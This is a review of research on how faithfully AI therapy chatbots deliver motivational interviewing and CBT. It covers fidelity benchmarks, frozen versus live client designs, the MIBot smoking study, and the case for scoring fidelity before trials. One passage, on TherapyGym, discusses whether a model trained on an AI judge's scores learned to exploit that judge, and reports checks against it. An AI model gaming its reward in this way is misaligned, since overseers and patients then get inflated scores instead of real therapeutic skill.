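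The evidence that technique matters is strongest for anxiety. Of the six competence items that predicted improvement in Ginzburg and colleagues' study, four concerned procedures specific to the treatment, such as choosing the right strategy for a patient's beliefs about social situations. Schünemann and colleagues also found that humanistic therapies, which rely heavily on an empathic relationship, did worse against other therapies in trials on anxiety disorders, although that analysis was exploratory. A plausible reason is that many anxious patients have to do something frightening to get better, and a warm relationship alone may not get them to do it. Even in anxiety, though, explanations based on technique and on the relationship overlap, because patients are more likely to attempt a frightening exercise with a therapist they trust.

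### Predicting improvement and checking delivery

According to the encyclopedia entry *Therapist Adherence and Competence in Psychotherapy Research* (2015), researchers developed fidelity scales to check that therapists in a study delivered the treatment it was supposed to test. They only later began to use the scores to predict outcome, the use discussed so far, by testing whether patients whose therapists score higher improve more.

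Suppose researchers run a trial of a motivational interviewing (MI) chatbot for drinkers, and every conversation scores 4 out of 5 for fidelity. The scores cannot predict who will drink less, because they are all the same. But they do show that the users received reasonably good MI, so the trial is a test of MI delivered by a chatbot. If every conversation had scored 1 because the chatbot lectured its users, the scores still could not predict who would drink less, but the trial would be a test of lecturing. A null result would then be no reason to give up on MI.

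A fidelity scale can predict outcome only if its scores vary between patients and correlate with their outcomes. To check whether a session delivered the intended treatment, the scale only has to distinguish that treatment from something else, as in the study by Pillai and colleagues, where a language model scored CBT sessions higher than supportive contact. A scale could do this perfectly and still have no correlation with outcome among therapists who all deliver the treatment well.

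Schünemann and colleagues compared trials of humanistic therapies in which outside raters had confirmed adherence with trials that lacked such a check, and found no significant difference in results. Checking is still useful because, although it does not make a treatment work better, it lets readers know whether therapists followed their manuals. Therapists in the unchecked trials may have followed theirs just as closely, but readers cannot tell.

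Because the correlations are weak, these meta-analyses give little reason to expect that users of an MI chatbot with a fidelity score of 4.2 will drink less than users of one that scores 3.8. A chatbot that scores 1.5 may not be delivering MI at all, and its developer should not advertise it as MI even if its users drink less.

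## How faithfully AI systems deliver therapy

Most language models now score far higher on fidelity to motivational interviewing than a chatbot that only lectures its users would. Jha and colleagues scored ten models on the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) scale and found fair to good fidelity in nearly all of them. The best three outscored a psychiatrist on the psychiatrist's own sessions. Other researchers have reported much lower scores, mainly from conversations in which the client could reply to the model.

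### Ten models and a psychiatrist

Jha and colleagues chose three proprietary models and seven open ones, which anyone can download and run, from a public leaderboard in May 2025. They gave each model the same long prompt and had it reply to clients in two sets of transcripts.

The first set has 96 written transcripts that the team based on training videos and remembered conversations with clients. An addiction psychiatrist rewrote all the therapist's lines to follow MI as closely as she could, with no time limit. The second set has 34 recorded sessions with 30 patients, mostly about alcohol or opioids, in which a psychiatrist had to answer on the spot. The models are therefore compared with a specialist's best work in the first set and ordinary work in the second.

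Two raters, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, scored the transcripts without being told who the therapist was. The blinding was imperfect for the written set because one rater had written the human therapist's lines and may well have recognised them.

On the written set, all ten models reached the "good" threshold for global ratings and complex reflections. They did less well on the ratio of reflections to questions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 had a median above 2, and two of the open models did not reach "fair". None of the models confronted clients or gave advice without permission. The psychiatrist affirmed clients, stressed their autonomy and sought their collaboration more often than any model did, but the MITI has no threshold for those behaviours.

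Gemini, Gemma and Grok 3 went on to the recorded sessions.

| | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |
| Sessions ranked first | 7 of 34 | 26 of 34 (Gemini) |

By these figures, an addiction specialist treating real patients just misses the "fair" threshold of 40% for complex reflections. The specialist may have been mediocre, or the threshold may be a poor guide to ordinary good practice.

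The written set partly supports the second reading. In that set, the psychiatrist wrote to follow MI as closely as possible, and only Grok 3 and Gemini were close competitors. The models were always prompted to follow MI closely. Their prompt describes well-timed reflections as the most difficult and effective MI skill and calls for reflections that add something. In the clinic, the psychiatrist was trying to help a patient. This difference in aims probably explains part of the models' lead on the recorded sessions.

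Jha and colleagues also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the therapist's lines in 288 versions of the written transcripts. The psychiatrists knew that models had written the therapist's lines in two-thirds of them. They were right 56% of the time, but would have been right 67% of the time if they had labelled every transcript AI. They labelled 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human's as AI.

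The models' replies can pass for a specialist's written ones, which averaged about 20 words a turn. With the recorded sessions, a reader could probably have told the psychiatrist from Gemma by length alone, since the psychiatrist's replies had a median of 7 words and Gemma's had a median of 45.

### What a frozen client hides

In both sets, the clients' lines were fixed before any model wrote a word. The procedure is as follows.

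1. The program keeps the first two exchanges of the original session.
2. It shows the model the session up to the client's next line, including the human therapist's earlier replies, and asks for one reply.
3. It puts that reply into a new copy of the session, followed by whatever the client said next in the original.
4. It repeats this to the end, always showing the model the human's earlier replies and never the model's own.

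The method gives every therapist the same clients, so no therapist scores higher because of an easier client. The clients in the recorded set are real patients, but no patient is exposed to an untested chatbot.

When Gemini's replies replace the therapist's in a copy of a session, the client's lines are still answers to the therapist. In one recorded session, a patient says that his father drank his liquor straight. The psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?" and the patient replies, "No, nothing." Gemini's copy replaces the question with a reflection about how the experience had drawn a clear line for the patient about drinking, so "No, nothing" looks like a rejection of the reflection. Gemini never has to respond to that apparent rejection, because its next prompt contains the psychiatrist's question instead of the reflection.

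When the client's lines are fixed in advance, a bad reply also doesn't change what the client says next. Suppose a model tells the woman who has 20 drinks a week that she is letting her children down. In a live chat, she might defend her drinking or close the app. With fixed lines, she still says she'd like to get up with the children on Saturdays, because she is answering a better counsellor's question about Saturdays.

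For the same reason, the method cannot test whether a model brings out change talk. Every copy of a session contains the same client statements, so the share of change talk would be the same however good or bad the therapist was. The design therefore cannot test the first premise of the argument for measuring fidelity, that MI-adherent behaviour causes change talk.

The models also benefit from the psychiatrist's earlier work. A typical recorded session has more than 60 therapist turns. By the fortieth, the psychiatrist has built trust and chosen what to talk about, so the model only has to add a good sentence.

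The method is unfair to the models in one respect. Gemma told the patient, "It sounds like witnessing that was incredibly unsettling," and its next reply included, "It sounds like witnessing that was incredibly distressing." Gemma could not have detected the repetition, because its input for the second reply did not include the first. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated single turns in context, not a whole conversation led by a model.

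Researchers have also compared a model's replies directly with a human's by keeping the client's words fixed. Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, had GPT-4o mini reply at 3,706 points in 154 good motivational interviewing sessions. The similarity in meaning between its replies and the therapists' was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is identical. A second program rated how well each reply suited the context, with an average of 0.72 out of 1. The two scores were uncorrelated (−0.01).

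Neither figure is a fidelity score. When the woman says that wine is how she switches off, one good counsellor might reflect that back to her and another might ask about her Saturdays, so their replies would have little in common. It is hard to say whether 0.29 is low without knowing how similar two human therapists' replies would be. The differences in strategy are more informative. The therapists more often clarified a point or ended the session, while the model more often expressed empathy, reflected and kept the conversation going. The model's replies were also much longer. Venkat Bhat, the study's senior author, told the University of Toronto that sounding supportive is not the same as being safe and effective.

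### Lower scores in live conversations

Jha and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 in which the client could respond to the model. Oster and colleagues had GPT-4o hold 45-minute sessions with human actors playing patients. Kiuchi and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus provide counselling in Japanese, with Claude 3 Opus also playing the client. Global ratings in both studies were well below those in the Bengaluru study.

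In a third study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese-language models on MI conversations and used clients whose lines were fixed in advance. The figures below come from Jha and colleagues' account of an earlier version of that work.

| Study | Client | Global ratings (1 to 5) | Complex reflections | Reflection-to-question ratio |
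|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, recorded sessions | Frozen | Above 4 | 96% to 99% | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Frozen | About 4 | 24% to 31% | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Oster and colleagues | Live, human actor | 2.5 technical, 2.7 relational | – | – |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Live, language model | 2 to 3.5 | – | – |

GPT-4o's scores with the actors fall below even the "fair" thresholds of 3 for technical skill and 3.5 for relational skill. Jha and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may be due to the way researchers generated the replies, the use of Japanese, and a simpler prompt.

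Language is the weakest of these explanations, since the Chinese models had global ratings of about 4. The prompt has better support, because Oster and colleagues used a simple one and an experiment has tested the effect of guidance. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) had 43 people try four chatbots. One followed fixed rules, one was an LLM without special guidance, and two were LLMs that followed scripts written by psychology experts. The two guided LLMs did significantly better than the others on adherence to therapeutic principles, empathy and relevance. Full scripts may not be necessary, since in a ten-day follow-up study with 21 people, a chatbot with less than 40% of the scripted content was about as effective as one with all of it.

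The models in the live studies were also somewhat older, which may have contributed. But the benchmark by Jha and colleagues included Llama 3.3, which is from about the same time as GPT-4o, and several much smaller models, and all of them received good global ratings. A model doesn't seem to need exceptional ability to write a good MI reply when somebody else is running the session.

Both studies with frozen clients reported global ratings of about 4 or more, while both live studies reported 3.5 or less. This would be expected if sustaining a session is harder than adding single replies to a good one. But there are only four studies, and they also differ in prompt, model and language, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Raters may also differ between teams. The two raters in Bengaluru taught themselves the MITI from the manual and 20 example transcripts, then practised on 30 more.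 They agreed well with each other, but they might not agree with Oster's raters about what deserves a 4.

Researchers could settle much of this by testing one model, under the same prompt, with both frozen and live clients and having the same raters score all the transcripts.

Newer models would probably do at least as well, but their MITI scores might barely show any improvement. At least 96% of the reflections from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3, all 2025 models, were already complex. A successor could become much better at choosing what to reflect without raising that percentage.

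### MIBot and the 106 smokers

The study that measured the most steps from technique to outcome tested MIBot, a chatbot for smokers from the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) measured how closely it followed motivational interviewing (MI), how much change talk it brought out, how empathetic smokers found it and whether they became more confident about quitting.

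MIBot runs on GPT-4o, the model that scored poorly in Oster's tests with actors. The team started with a short prompt that relied on the model's existing knowledge of MI. Clinicians then read practice conversations and found that the chatbot wrote too much, made assumptions about people's smoking, brought up smoking before building rapport and started planning too early. The final prompt addresses each of these problems. For example, it instructs the chatbot to start planning only after sustain talk has declined.

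The team recruited smokers online and paid them £5.50 for the session and £1 for a follow-up survey a week later. They kept 106 people from a pool of 159. Nearly all of the 106 had given 5 or less out of 10 when rating their confidence that they could quit. Each had one conversation with MIBot, typically about 20 minutes long.

| | MIBot | Good human sessions | Poor human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
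| MI-consistent counsellor utterances | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Client's share of change talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

The human sessions are transcripts of counselling demonstrations from public websites and cover many kinds of behaviour. This makes the comparison of change talk a loose one, because smokers who signed up for a smoking study may speak more in favour of change than people in demonstration videos.

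The 98% figure is also a little generous. GPT-4o both generated the counselling and coded it, though its codes agreed reasonably well with those of four people on ten transcripts (κ = 0.68 for the group). The team also counted every question as MI-consistent, while the MISC counts only open ones. They think this made little difference because MIBot rarely asked closed questions.

Smokers rated MIBot's empathy at 42 out of 50 on average, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. Eleven per cent gave MIBot full marks, compared with 48% for the nurses. MIBot scored highest on being positive and lowest on making a plan of action. Acceptability was high, with 92% saying they had enjoyed the conversation, but only 66% found it helpful.

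Average confidence in quitting rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.6 just after it. A week later it was still 4.5, and this 1.7-point gain is the study's main result. Ratings of how important it was to quit rose by 0.5, but readiness to quit did not change significantly.

### What the smokers' gain in confidence leaves open

Some of the gain would probably have occurred without MIBot, and the study had no control group to measure how much. The team selected people with low confidence, so regression to the mean should raise their average score. Suppose smokers in general average 5 on this scale and the correlation between scores a week apart is 0.7. A group that starts at 2.8 should then average 5 − 0.7 × 2.2, or about 3.5, a week later, which would account for 0.7 of the 1.7-point gain.

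The pattern of gains fits this too. Mahmood (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*, a master's thesis on the same study, reports that people whose confidence started at 0 or 1 gained 2.2 points, while those who started at 4 or 5 gained 1.5. Only three people started above 5, and they lost 1.7. Mahmood attributes this loss to regression to the mean but takes the large gains among those who started lowest as a sign that MIBot helps the least confident most, although regression would produce those gains as well.

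The sudden rise within a single sitting is harder to attribute to regression alone. The conversation may have caused it, or participants may have given the answer they thought the people paying them wanted, a possibility Ali and colleagues raise.

Confidence is also a different outcome from quitting. In the week before the conversation, 34 of the smokers tried to go at least a day without smoking, and 37 tried in the week after. Mahmood emphasises the 15 people who made a new attempt, which is 14% of the sample and in line with other brief treatments. But 12 people who had tried the week before did not try again, so the net gain was three people.

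The nearest thing to a comparison group is the 100 users of an earlier version of MIBot, which asked scripted questions and used GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model, to write the reflections. Their confidence rose by 1.3 points, which is not significantly different from the 1.7-point rise with the new version. But the new version scored higher for perceived empathy, at 42 against 36 (d = 0.70).

Mahmood suggests that the core of MI, which both versions share, produced most of the gain in confidence. But both studies also recruited smokers with low confidence and asked them about quitting before and after a chat about it, so the results are compatible with MI producing most of the gain or very little of it. The results are another example of users liking one chatbot considerably more than another without a clear difference in outcome, although users were not randomly assigned to the two versions.

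Mahmood then looked for characteristics that predicted which smokers gained most. Five stood out, and together they explained 34% of the variance:

- low confidence at the start (β = −0.31)
- a recent attempt to quit (0.28)
- a longer conversation (0.21)
- a larger share of change talk (0.18)
- being under 40 (0.15)

Change talk therefore predicted the gain, but weakly. A smoker whose share of change talk was one standard deviation (about 26 percentage points) higher would be expected to gain about 0.4 points more on the ten-point scale. The coefficient is close to the correlation of 0.16 that Magill and colleagues found between the balance of client speech and improvement under human counsellors. Like that correlation, it may be weak evidence of causation, because a smoker who says "I think I could do it" is both producing change talk and expressing confidence.

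Fidelity is not on the list, and could hardly have been, because nearly every conversation was close to 100% MI-consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Testing whether fidelity matters would require randomly assigning smokers to either the existing MIBot or a version that follows MI less well.

### Cognitive behavioural therapy

Besides listening well, a CBT therapist has to choose a technique that suits the problem, teach it and set homework. Language models are worse at these tasks than at expressing understanding.

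*Move by Move* (2026) sorts what therapists do into types of move and compares models with human clinicians. It reports that models ask too many questions and, in some settings, rarely teach skills or explain how a problem works. Since teaching and explaining are central to CBT, a model that rarely does either is probably not delivering it, even if the conversation is supportive. The paper's remedy is to give the model a menu of moves and have it select one before writing each reply. This could bring the mix of moves closer to a human clinician's, but a chatbot with the right mix could still teach a breathing exercise at the wrong moment.

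*CCD-CBT* (2026) reports a similar weakness in scores on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). The models it tested did reasonably well on general counselling skills but worse on those specific to CBT, especially choosing a strategy for change. The paper's own system, which works from a diagram of the client's beliefs, scored 4.90 for understanding and 4.36 for strategy. Removing the CBT component lowered the strategy score only to 4.11, so these scores may reflect general competence as much as CBT skill.

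A chatbot can follow a treatment protocol but still struggle to adapt it to the person. In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) tested the first session of behavioural activation delivered by Cady, a GPT-4o chatbot for young people with depression. Behavioural activation is a treatment related to CBT in which patients plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. Cady takes users through seven phases, from building rapport to reviewing the plan, and checks that each phase is complete before starting the next.

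To avoid exposing depressed people to an untested system, the researchers had language models play the patients. They started from five real cases used in training therapists and varied features such as severity, openness and attitude to chatbots to create 2,112 artificial users. Ten psychotherapists rated conversations with 48 of them. The therapists found Cady's delivery of the treatment promising, but its activity plans were not always appropriate. In the terms used for human therapists, an inappropriate plan can show adherence without competence. For example, a plan to go running every morning would complete the planning phase but might be far too much for somebody who can barely get out of bed.

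Pillai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rollwage and colleagues in which specially enhanced models approached or exceeded clinicians' competence on the CTRS. McFadyen, who co-authored that study, found no advantage over a CBT workbook in a separate trial of the Limbic Care chatbot. The two studies may have used different systems, but the trial is a reason not to assume that a model as competent as a clinician will get the same results. Pillai and colleagues add that studies of competence, including Bedi and colleagues' comparison of models with clinicians, score synthetic, role-played or model-generated conversations.

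### Clients played by language models

Artificial clients can respond to what the chatbot says, unlike clients whose lines are fixed in advance. But Jha and colleagues rejected artificial clients because earlier studies had found them too compliant and agreeable, which can inflate a therapist's ratings. The therapists who read Cady's conversations judged its artificial users only moderately authentic.

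Mahmood tried to make more realistic simulated clients by giving a language model the characteristics of each of the 106 smokers in the MIBot study. These "doppelgängers" talked to a counsellor, and their share of change talk correlated at 0.57 with that of the smokers they were modelled on, which is a good result for a simulation. They produced 54% less change talk with a confrontational chatbot than with one that followed motivational interviewing (MI).

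That sensitivity makes simulated clients useful for identifying bad counsellors, but it is weak evidence about real smokers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about MI, including the claim that confrontation makes people resist, so a model playing a client may be reproducing what the theory predicts. A chatbot that follows the textbook should do well with such clients, whether or not real clients behave the same way.

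### How scores can rise without better therapy

The near-perfect percentages of complex reflections result partly from the MITI's rule of counting at most one reflection per turn, which favours long replies. Jha and colleagues note that the models often put several reflections into one reply. With three reflections in every reply, a model could score 96% even if only 66% of its reflective sentences were complex.

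The reflection-to-question ratio may depend on a single line of the prompt. Jha and colleagues told their models that ending every response with a question can seem mechanical, and that they shouldn't ask questions for the sake of it. Their three best models had ratios from 2.8 to 8.7 on the recorded sessions, while MIBot and the Chinese models had ratios of 1.1 to 1.3. The line may well be good advice, but adding it could raise a model's rating from "fair" to "good" without improving its reflections.

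Longer replies also reduce the client's share of the conversation. In the psychiatrist's recorded sessions, clients spoke about 1.8 words for every word from the therapist. The median client turn was 19 words, so a therapist who replied with Gemma's 45 words would say more than twice as much as the client. MIBot's utterances were short but so numerous that they totalled roughly 845 words per conversation, compared with the smoker's 160. People type less than they say aloud, which explains some of the imbalance. Still, MI is supposed to have clients talk themselves into changing, and MIBot was 98% MI-consistent even though it produced about five-sixths of the words.

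Jha and colleagues penalised wordiness lightly in their rankings. They ranked the therapists on five measures, including brevity, and averaged the ranks. The gap between the psychiatrist's 7 words and Gemini's 27 therefore counts as one place, as does the gap between Gemma's 45 and Grok's 45.8.

A developer can also train a model to raise its fidelity score. The method resembles training on users' approval, except that the reward comes from a scale designed for rating therapists. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way for CBT.

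1. The model holds four conversations with the same simulated patient, with five turns each for patient and therapist.
2. A second language model, the judge, rates each conversation on nine CTRS skills. The researchers left out the other two because human raters agreed on them too poorly.
3. The training algorithm compares the four scores and makes the replies in the better conversations more likely. Every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, so a clumsy reply in a good session is reinforced along with the rest.
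4. The process repeats with thousands of other simulated patients.

Two CBT practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before the training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Focusing on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 |
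| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average of all nine | 0.15 | 0.57 |

That very large improvement brings a tiny model close to the usual standard for competence in trials, 40 out of 66 (0.61). Agenda-setting and homework remained the weakest skills. Five replies may be too few to set an agenda, explore the problem and choose a suitable task.

Checks by Huang and colleagues make it unlikely that the model merely learned to exploit a quirk of the judge that scored it. Two other language models and an outside clinician also preferred the trained version, and it did better with two kinds of simulated patient that were not used in training. Its scores also rose on the two skills that the reward did not cover. Padding replies or adding CBT jargon did not raise the judge's scores.

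Huang and colleagues' results don't show that their judge measures CBT in particular. When they ran it on 133 sessions by human counsellors from the AnnoMI collection, it scored the good sessions higher than the poor ones on every skill (0.41 against 0.13 overall). But Ali and colleagues describe AnnoMI as demonstrations of motivational interviewing (MI), and there is no particular reason to expect good MI sessions to contain more CBT homework or agenda-setting than poor ones. The judge therefore seems to respond partly to good counselling in general, and a model trained on its scores could earn reward for better general counselling without delivering more CBT.

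The patients in these conversations were all simulated, so none got better or worse as a result. The reward would not have trained the model to use a well-timed silence or a shorter session, even if that would have helped a real patient more.

The reward also has to cover whatever the fidelity scale leaves out. Huang and colleagues added up the nine skill scores and subtracted 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety failure, such as not responding to an imminent risk of harm. Under that formula, ignoring a crisis lowers the reward as much as losing 0.6 of a point on one skill's 0-to-6 scale. With this small penalty, the share of conversations that practitioners rated as failing to address a crisis fell from 0.5 to 0.2, although the share failing to address abuse stayed at 0.2. The average failure rate, as rated by the judge, was 0.38 before any training, 0.13 after training with the penalty,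 and 0.43 after training on CBT skill alone.

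## The case for measuring fidelity before efficacy

Jha and colleagues want researchers to score a chatbot's fidelity before running trials with patients. The best reason for this order is that a trial can't test a therapy its participants didn't receive, which is true whether or not fidelity predicts outcome. High fidelity scores don't show that a chatbot makes anyone better, and most of the AI systems with high scores were responding to simulated clients or to clients whose lines were fixed.

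People who evaluate public programmes use the term "type III error" for judging a programme by its results when nobody delivered it as planned. In statistics, a type I error is finding an effect that does not exist, and a type II error is missing one that does. A larger sample makes a type II error less likely but doesn't help with a type III error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong treatment's effect. Mitroff and Bonoma define an "error of the third kind" more broadly, as the probability of conducting the wrong experiment, which could also cover a badly chosen question.

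The error matters most for a therapy that has a good record. Jha and colleagues cite a 2023 review as finding that motivational interviewing (MI) works better than no intervention for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. A developer who advertises an MI chatbot is relying on that record, which doesn't apply if the chatbot mostly gives tips.

### Four combinations of fidelity and benefit

Suppose a well-run trial compares an MI chatbot with a control group, and raters score the conversations.

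| | Users improved more than controls | Users did not improve more |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | The chatbot helped, and MI is a plausible reason | MI from this chatbot was no better than the comparison |
| Low fidelity | The chatbot helped, but not by delivering MI as the manual describes it | The chatbot did not help, and MI remains untested |

A trial that finds both high fidelity and a benefit doesn't prove that the MI techniques caused the benefit unless the control group received as much attention and had the same expectations.

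High fidelity without a benefit in a large enough trial is evidence against MI delivered this way. The control group's treatment also matters, because if both groups improved a lot, that treatment may simply have been good.

A chatbot that helps its users despite low fidelity is a success for them, whatever the therapy is called. The low fidelity becomes a problem when another team reads that "MI chatbots work", builds one from the MI manual, and ends up with a different treatment from the one that worked.

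If a chatbot delivers MI with low fidelity and its users don't benefit, it is reasonable to conclude that this particular chatbot doesn't work, but concluding that MI doesn't work through any chatbot would be a type III error. A health service deciding whether to buy the chatbot mainly needs to know whether users improved. Fidelity scores matter to anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the therapy or work out what to fix.

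### A null trial in which 30% of sessions were MI

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 heavy drinkers to a motivational interviewing (MI) chatbot and 200 to a drinking diary. Suppose also that good MI would lead people to have 4 fewer drinks a week at six months than the diary would, and that weekly drinking has a standard deviation of 12 drinks. If the chatbot delivers good MI, the trial has a 91% chance of detecting the difference.

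The chatbot group ends up having 0.8 fewer drinks a week than the diary group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 fewer to 1.6 more. The researchers report that motivational interviewing from a chatbot does not reduce drinking by close to 4 drinks a week.

Then somebody scores the conversations and finds that only 30% of the sessions met the threshold for fair MI. In the other 70%, the chatbot gave unsolicited advice. If those sessions had no effect, and the benefit is proportional to the share of sessions that were MI, the expected difference was 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 drinks instead of 4. The trial had a 17% chance of detecting that. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 1,570 people in each group, compared with about 140 for a difference of 4.

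Under the same assumptions, the researchers can estimate the effect of good MI by dividing their result by 0.3. That gives 2.7 fewer drinks a week, with an interval from 10.5 fewer to 5.2 more. This interval is too wide to show whether good MI reduces drinking, although the trial is fairly informative about the chatbot's effect.

Even this correction assumes that the bad sessions did no harm, and they may have. If unsolicited advice alone led a user to have 1.7 more drinks a week, the harm from the 70% of sessions that were bad would cancel the benefit from the other 30%.

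Comparing the diary group with only those users who had good sessions would not fix the trial, because users were not randomised to good sessions. A drinker who writes openly and already wants to change makes it easier for the chatbot to do motivational interviewing, and would probably have cut down more anyway.

Developers can also use fidelity scores to explain away a disappointing trial. If they can always say that the chatbot wasn't delivering real motivational interviewing (MI), no trial can count against MI. To prevent this, researchers should set the passing score before the trial and have raters score the sessions without knowing which users improved. If the sessions pass and the users do no better than the controls, the developer can't blame the result on poor fidelity.

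### Scoring transcripts before a trial and after an update

The researchers could have found the problem by scoring practice sessions before recruiting anyone. If 15 of 50 sessions had passed, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would have run from about 19% to 44%. Even at two hours per session, the scoring would have taken 100 hours, while the trial occupied 400 people for six months.

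Researchers can test fidelity before any patient uses the chatbot, either by simulating clients or, as in the study by Jha and colleagues, by using transcripts of earlier sessions. Such tests are better at ruling chatbots out than at approving them, since real clients may be harder to work with.

Fidelity scores are also useful after a trial, because the chatbot that people download may no longer be the one the researchers tested. Many developers build on another company's language model, and Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this company may change the model. Developers can't repeat a six-month trial after every update, but they can easily score another 50 sessions. If the share that passes has dropped from 90% to 30%, the old trial's results no longer apply.

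An unchanged score is less conclusive. It shows that the chatbot still does what the scale measures, but an update could have changed something else that matters to users, such as how the chatbot responds to a crisis.

### Staged treatment development

This idea is older than therapy chatbots. Researchers supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out a stage model for behavioural treatments in 2001, and Onken and colleagues revised it in 2014. In this model, researchers first create the treatment, write it down, develop a way to check its delivery and try it on a small scale. They then test its efficacy under research conditions and again with ordinary providers, study how well the treatment works in everyday care and finally try to spread it.

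In the revised model, a treatment is not fully developed until ordinary practitioners can deliver it with fidelity. But researchers may move back and forth between stages, so the model does not require fidelity to come first.

In 2004, an NIH group called the Behavior Change Consortium published recommendations on fidelity in health behaviour trials. They cover study design, provider training and treatment delivery, as well as whether clients understood the treatment and used it in their lives. Those last two go beyond fidelity as defined here, which concerns only the therapist, but they are worth checking in a chatbot trial. For example, the woman who has 20 drinks a week might receive excellent MI and make a plan not to drink on Fridays, but never look at the plan again.

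The psychologists Francheska Perepletchikova and Alan Kazdin argued in 2005 that researchers can't attribute change to a therapy without evidence that therapists delivered it. Two years later, with a colleague, they reviewed randomised trials in leading journals and found that researchers had dealt with fidelity adequately for only about 3.5% of the treatments. Psychotherapy researchers therefore built most of their evidence without meeting this standard, and making it compulsory for chatbots would demand more of them than the field has demanded of human therapists.

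At a federal advisory meeting in November 2025, Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, proposed testing therapy chatbots in stages. Developers would define what the therapy is meant to change in the client, show in a small study that the chatbot can safely change it, and only then run trials of efficacy and effectiveness. Experts would monitor the fidelity of the dialogue throughout (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

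Areán's first hurdle goes slightly beyond a fidelity score, since an MI chatbot would have to change what clients say about drinking as well as use good technique. This is a sensible addition because technique and client speech are only weakly related among trained counsellors.

### Objections and replies

Among therapists who are all reasonably good, fidelity predicts outcome only weakly. This is a serious problem for Jha and colleagues' premise that fidelity and efficacy go together, but fidelity scores can still be used to check what a trial tested. In the invented trial, the scores were useful because they showed that 70% of the sessions were not motivational interviewing. They would have been just as useful if fidelity had no correlation with outcome in the other 30%.

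Outcomes can be measured directly and at scale. Human therapists see a few dozen clients a year, while an app might get 50,000 new users. Its developer could randomly assign them to two versions and ask everyone about their drinking three months later. Even if only 10% answered, each group would have 2,500 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one drink a week.

Insurers and other payers also care most about outcomes. At the same meeting in November 2025, Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H said that they invest in measurable outcomes and worry that generative AI will engage users without providing clinical value.

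However, a large sample does not correct for the 90% who never answered. If the worse version drives away the people it fails, its remaining users may look healthier. Outcome data also arrive months after a bad chatbot has reached thousands of people. The objection is still strong, because a developer who can safely randomise users and follow up nearly all of them doesn't need fidelity scores to find out whether the product works, though the scores would help explain a failure.

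**A chatbot may help in ways that no manual describes.** It is available at 11 p.m., when the woman is looking at the bottle and no human counsellor is there. Perhaps 40 two-minute conversations at such moments would help her more than four good sessions of MI. These conversations might get very low MITI scores, partly because the scale was not designed for them.

That is a good reason not to reject a chatbot for failing to do motivational interviewing, but the developer should still describe the treatment. The developer could write down what the chatbot is supposed to do at 11 p.m. and score its fidelity to that description. Areán similarly recommended that researchers test any newly emerging therapeutic strategy in a separate trial.

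Fidelity standards written for human therapists may not suit chatbots. The MITI's counting rules favour long replies, for example, though researchers can correct for that by limiting the length of replies or counting every reflection. Setting thresholds is harder, because researchers can learn what score is good enough for a chatbot only by measuring outcomes for users of chatbots with different scores. A fidelity scale for chatbots therefore can't be finished before the first efficacy trials, which would have to use provisional thresholds and help to correct them.

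Researchers can measure fidelity and efficacy in the same trial and still interpret the results, because a chatbot stores every conversation and they can score the sessions afterward to find out which therapy they tested. But they might find out too late that it wasn't the therapy they intended, as in the invented trial. A reasonable compromise is to score a few dozen sessions before the trial, to catch a chatbot that plainly isn't delivering the therapy, and then a random sample from the trial itself.

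A session that is faithful to the treatment manual can still do harm. In Miller's own trial, following the manual may have weakened some clients' commitment. A fidelity score can't rule out such harm because it measures only whether the therapist followed the treatment model, which may be wrong for a particular client. Even a skilled rater can't detect some harms from a single session.

### Harms that neither ratings nor fidelity scores capture

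Suppose a woman talks to her chatbot until two every morning. She has stopped phoning her sister because the chatbot is easier to talk to. She uses it every day and gives it five stars, so it scores very well on the usual measures of acceptability. A rater who scores any 20 minutes of the conversation might find excellent motivational interviewing. Neither measure would show that she is sleeping badly and has become more isolated.

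*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes harm of this kind, which builds over days or weeks even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Its examples include compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisory meeting in November 2025 about patients who had wanted more contact with people but formed attachments to AI tools that undermined that goal.

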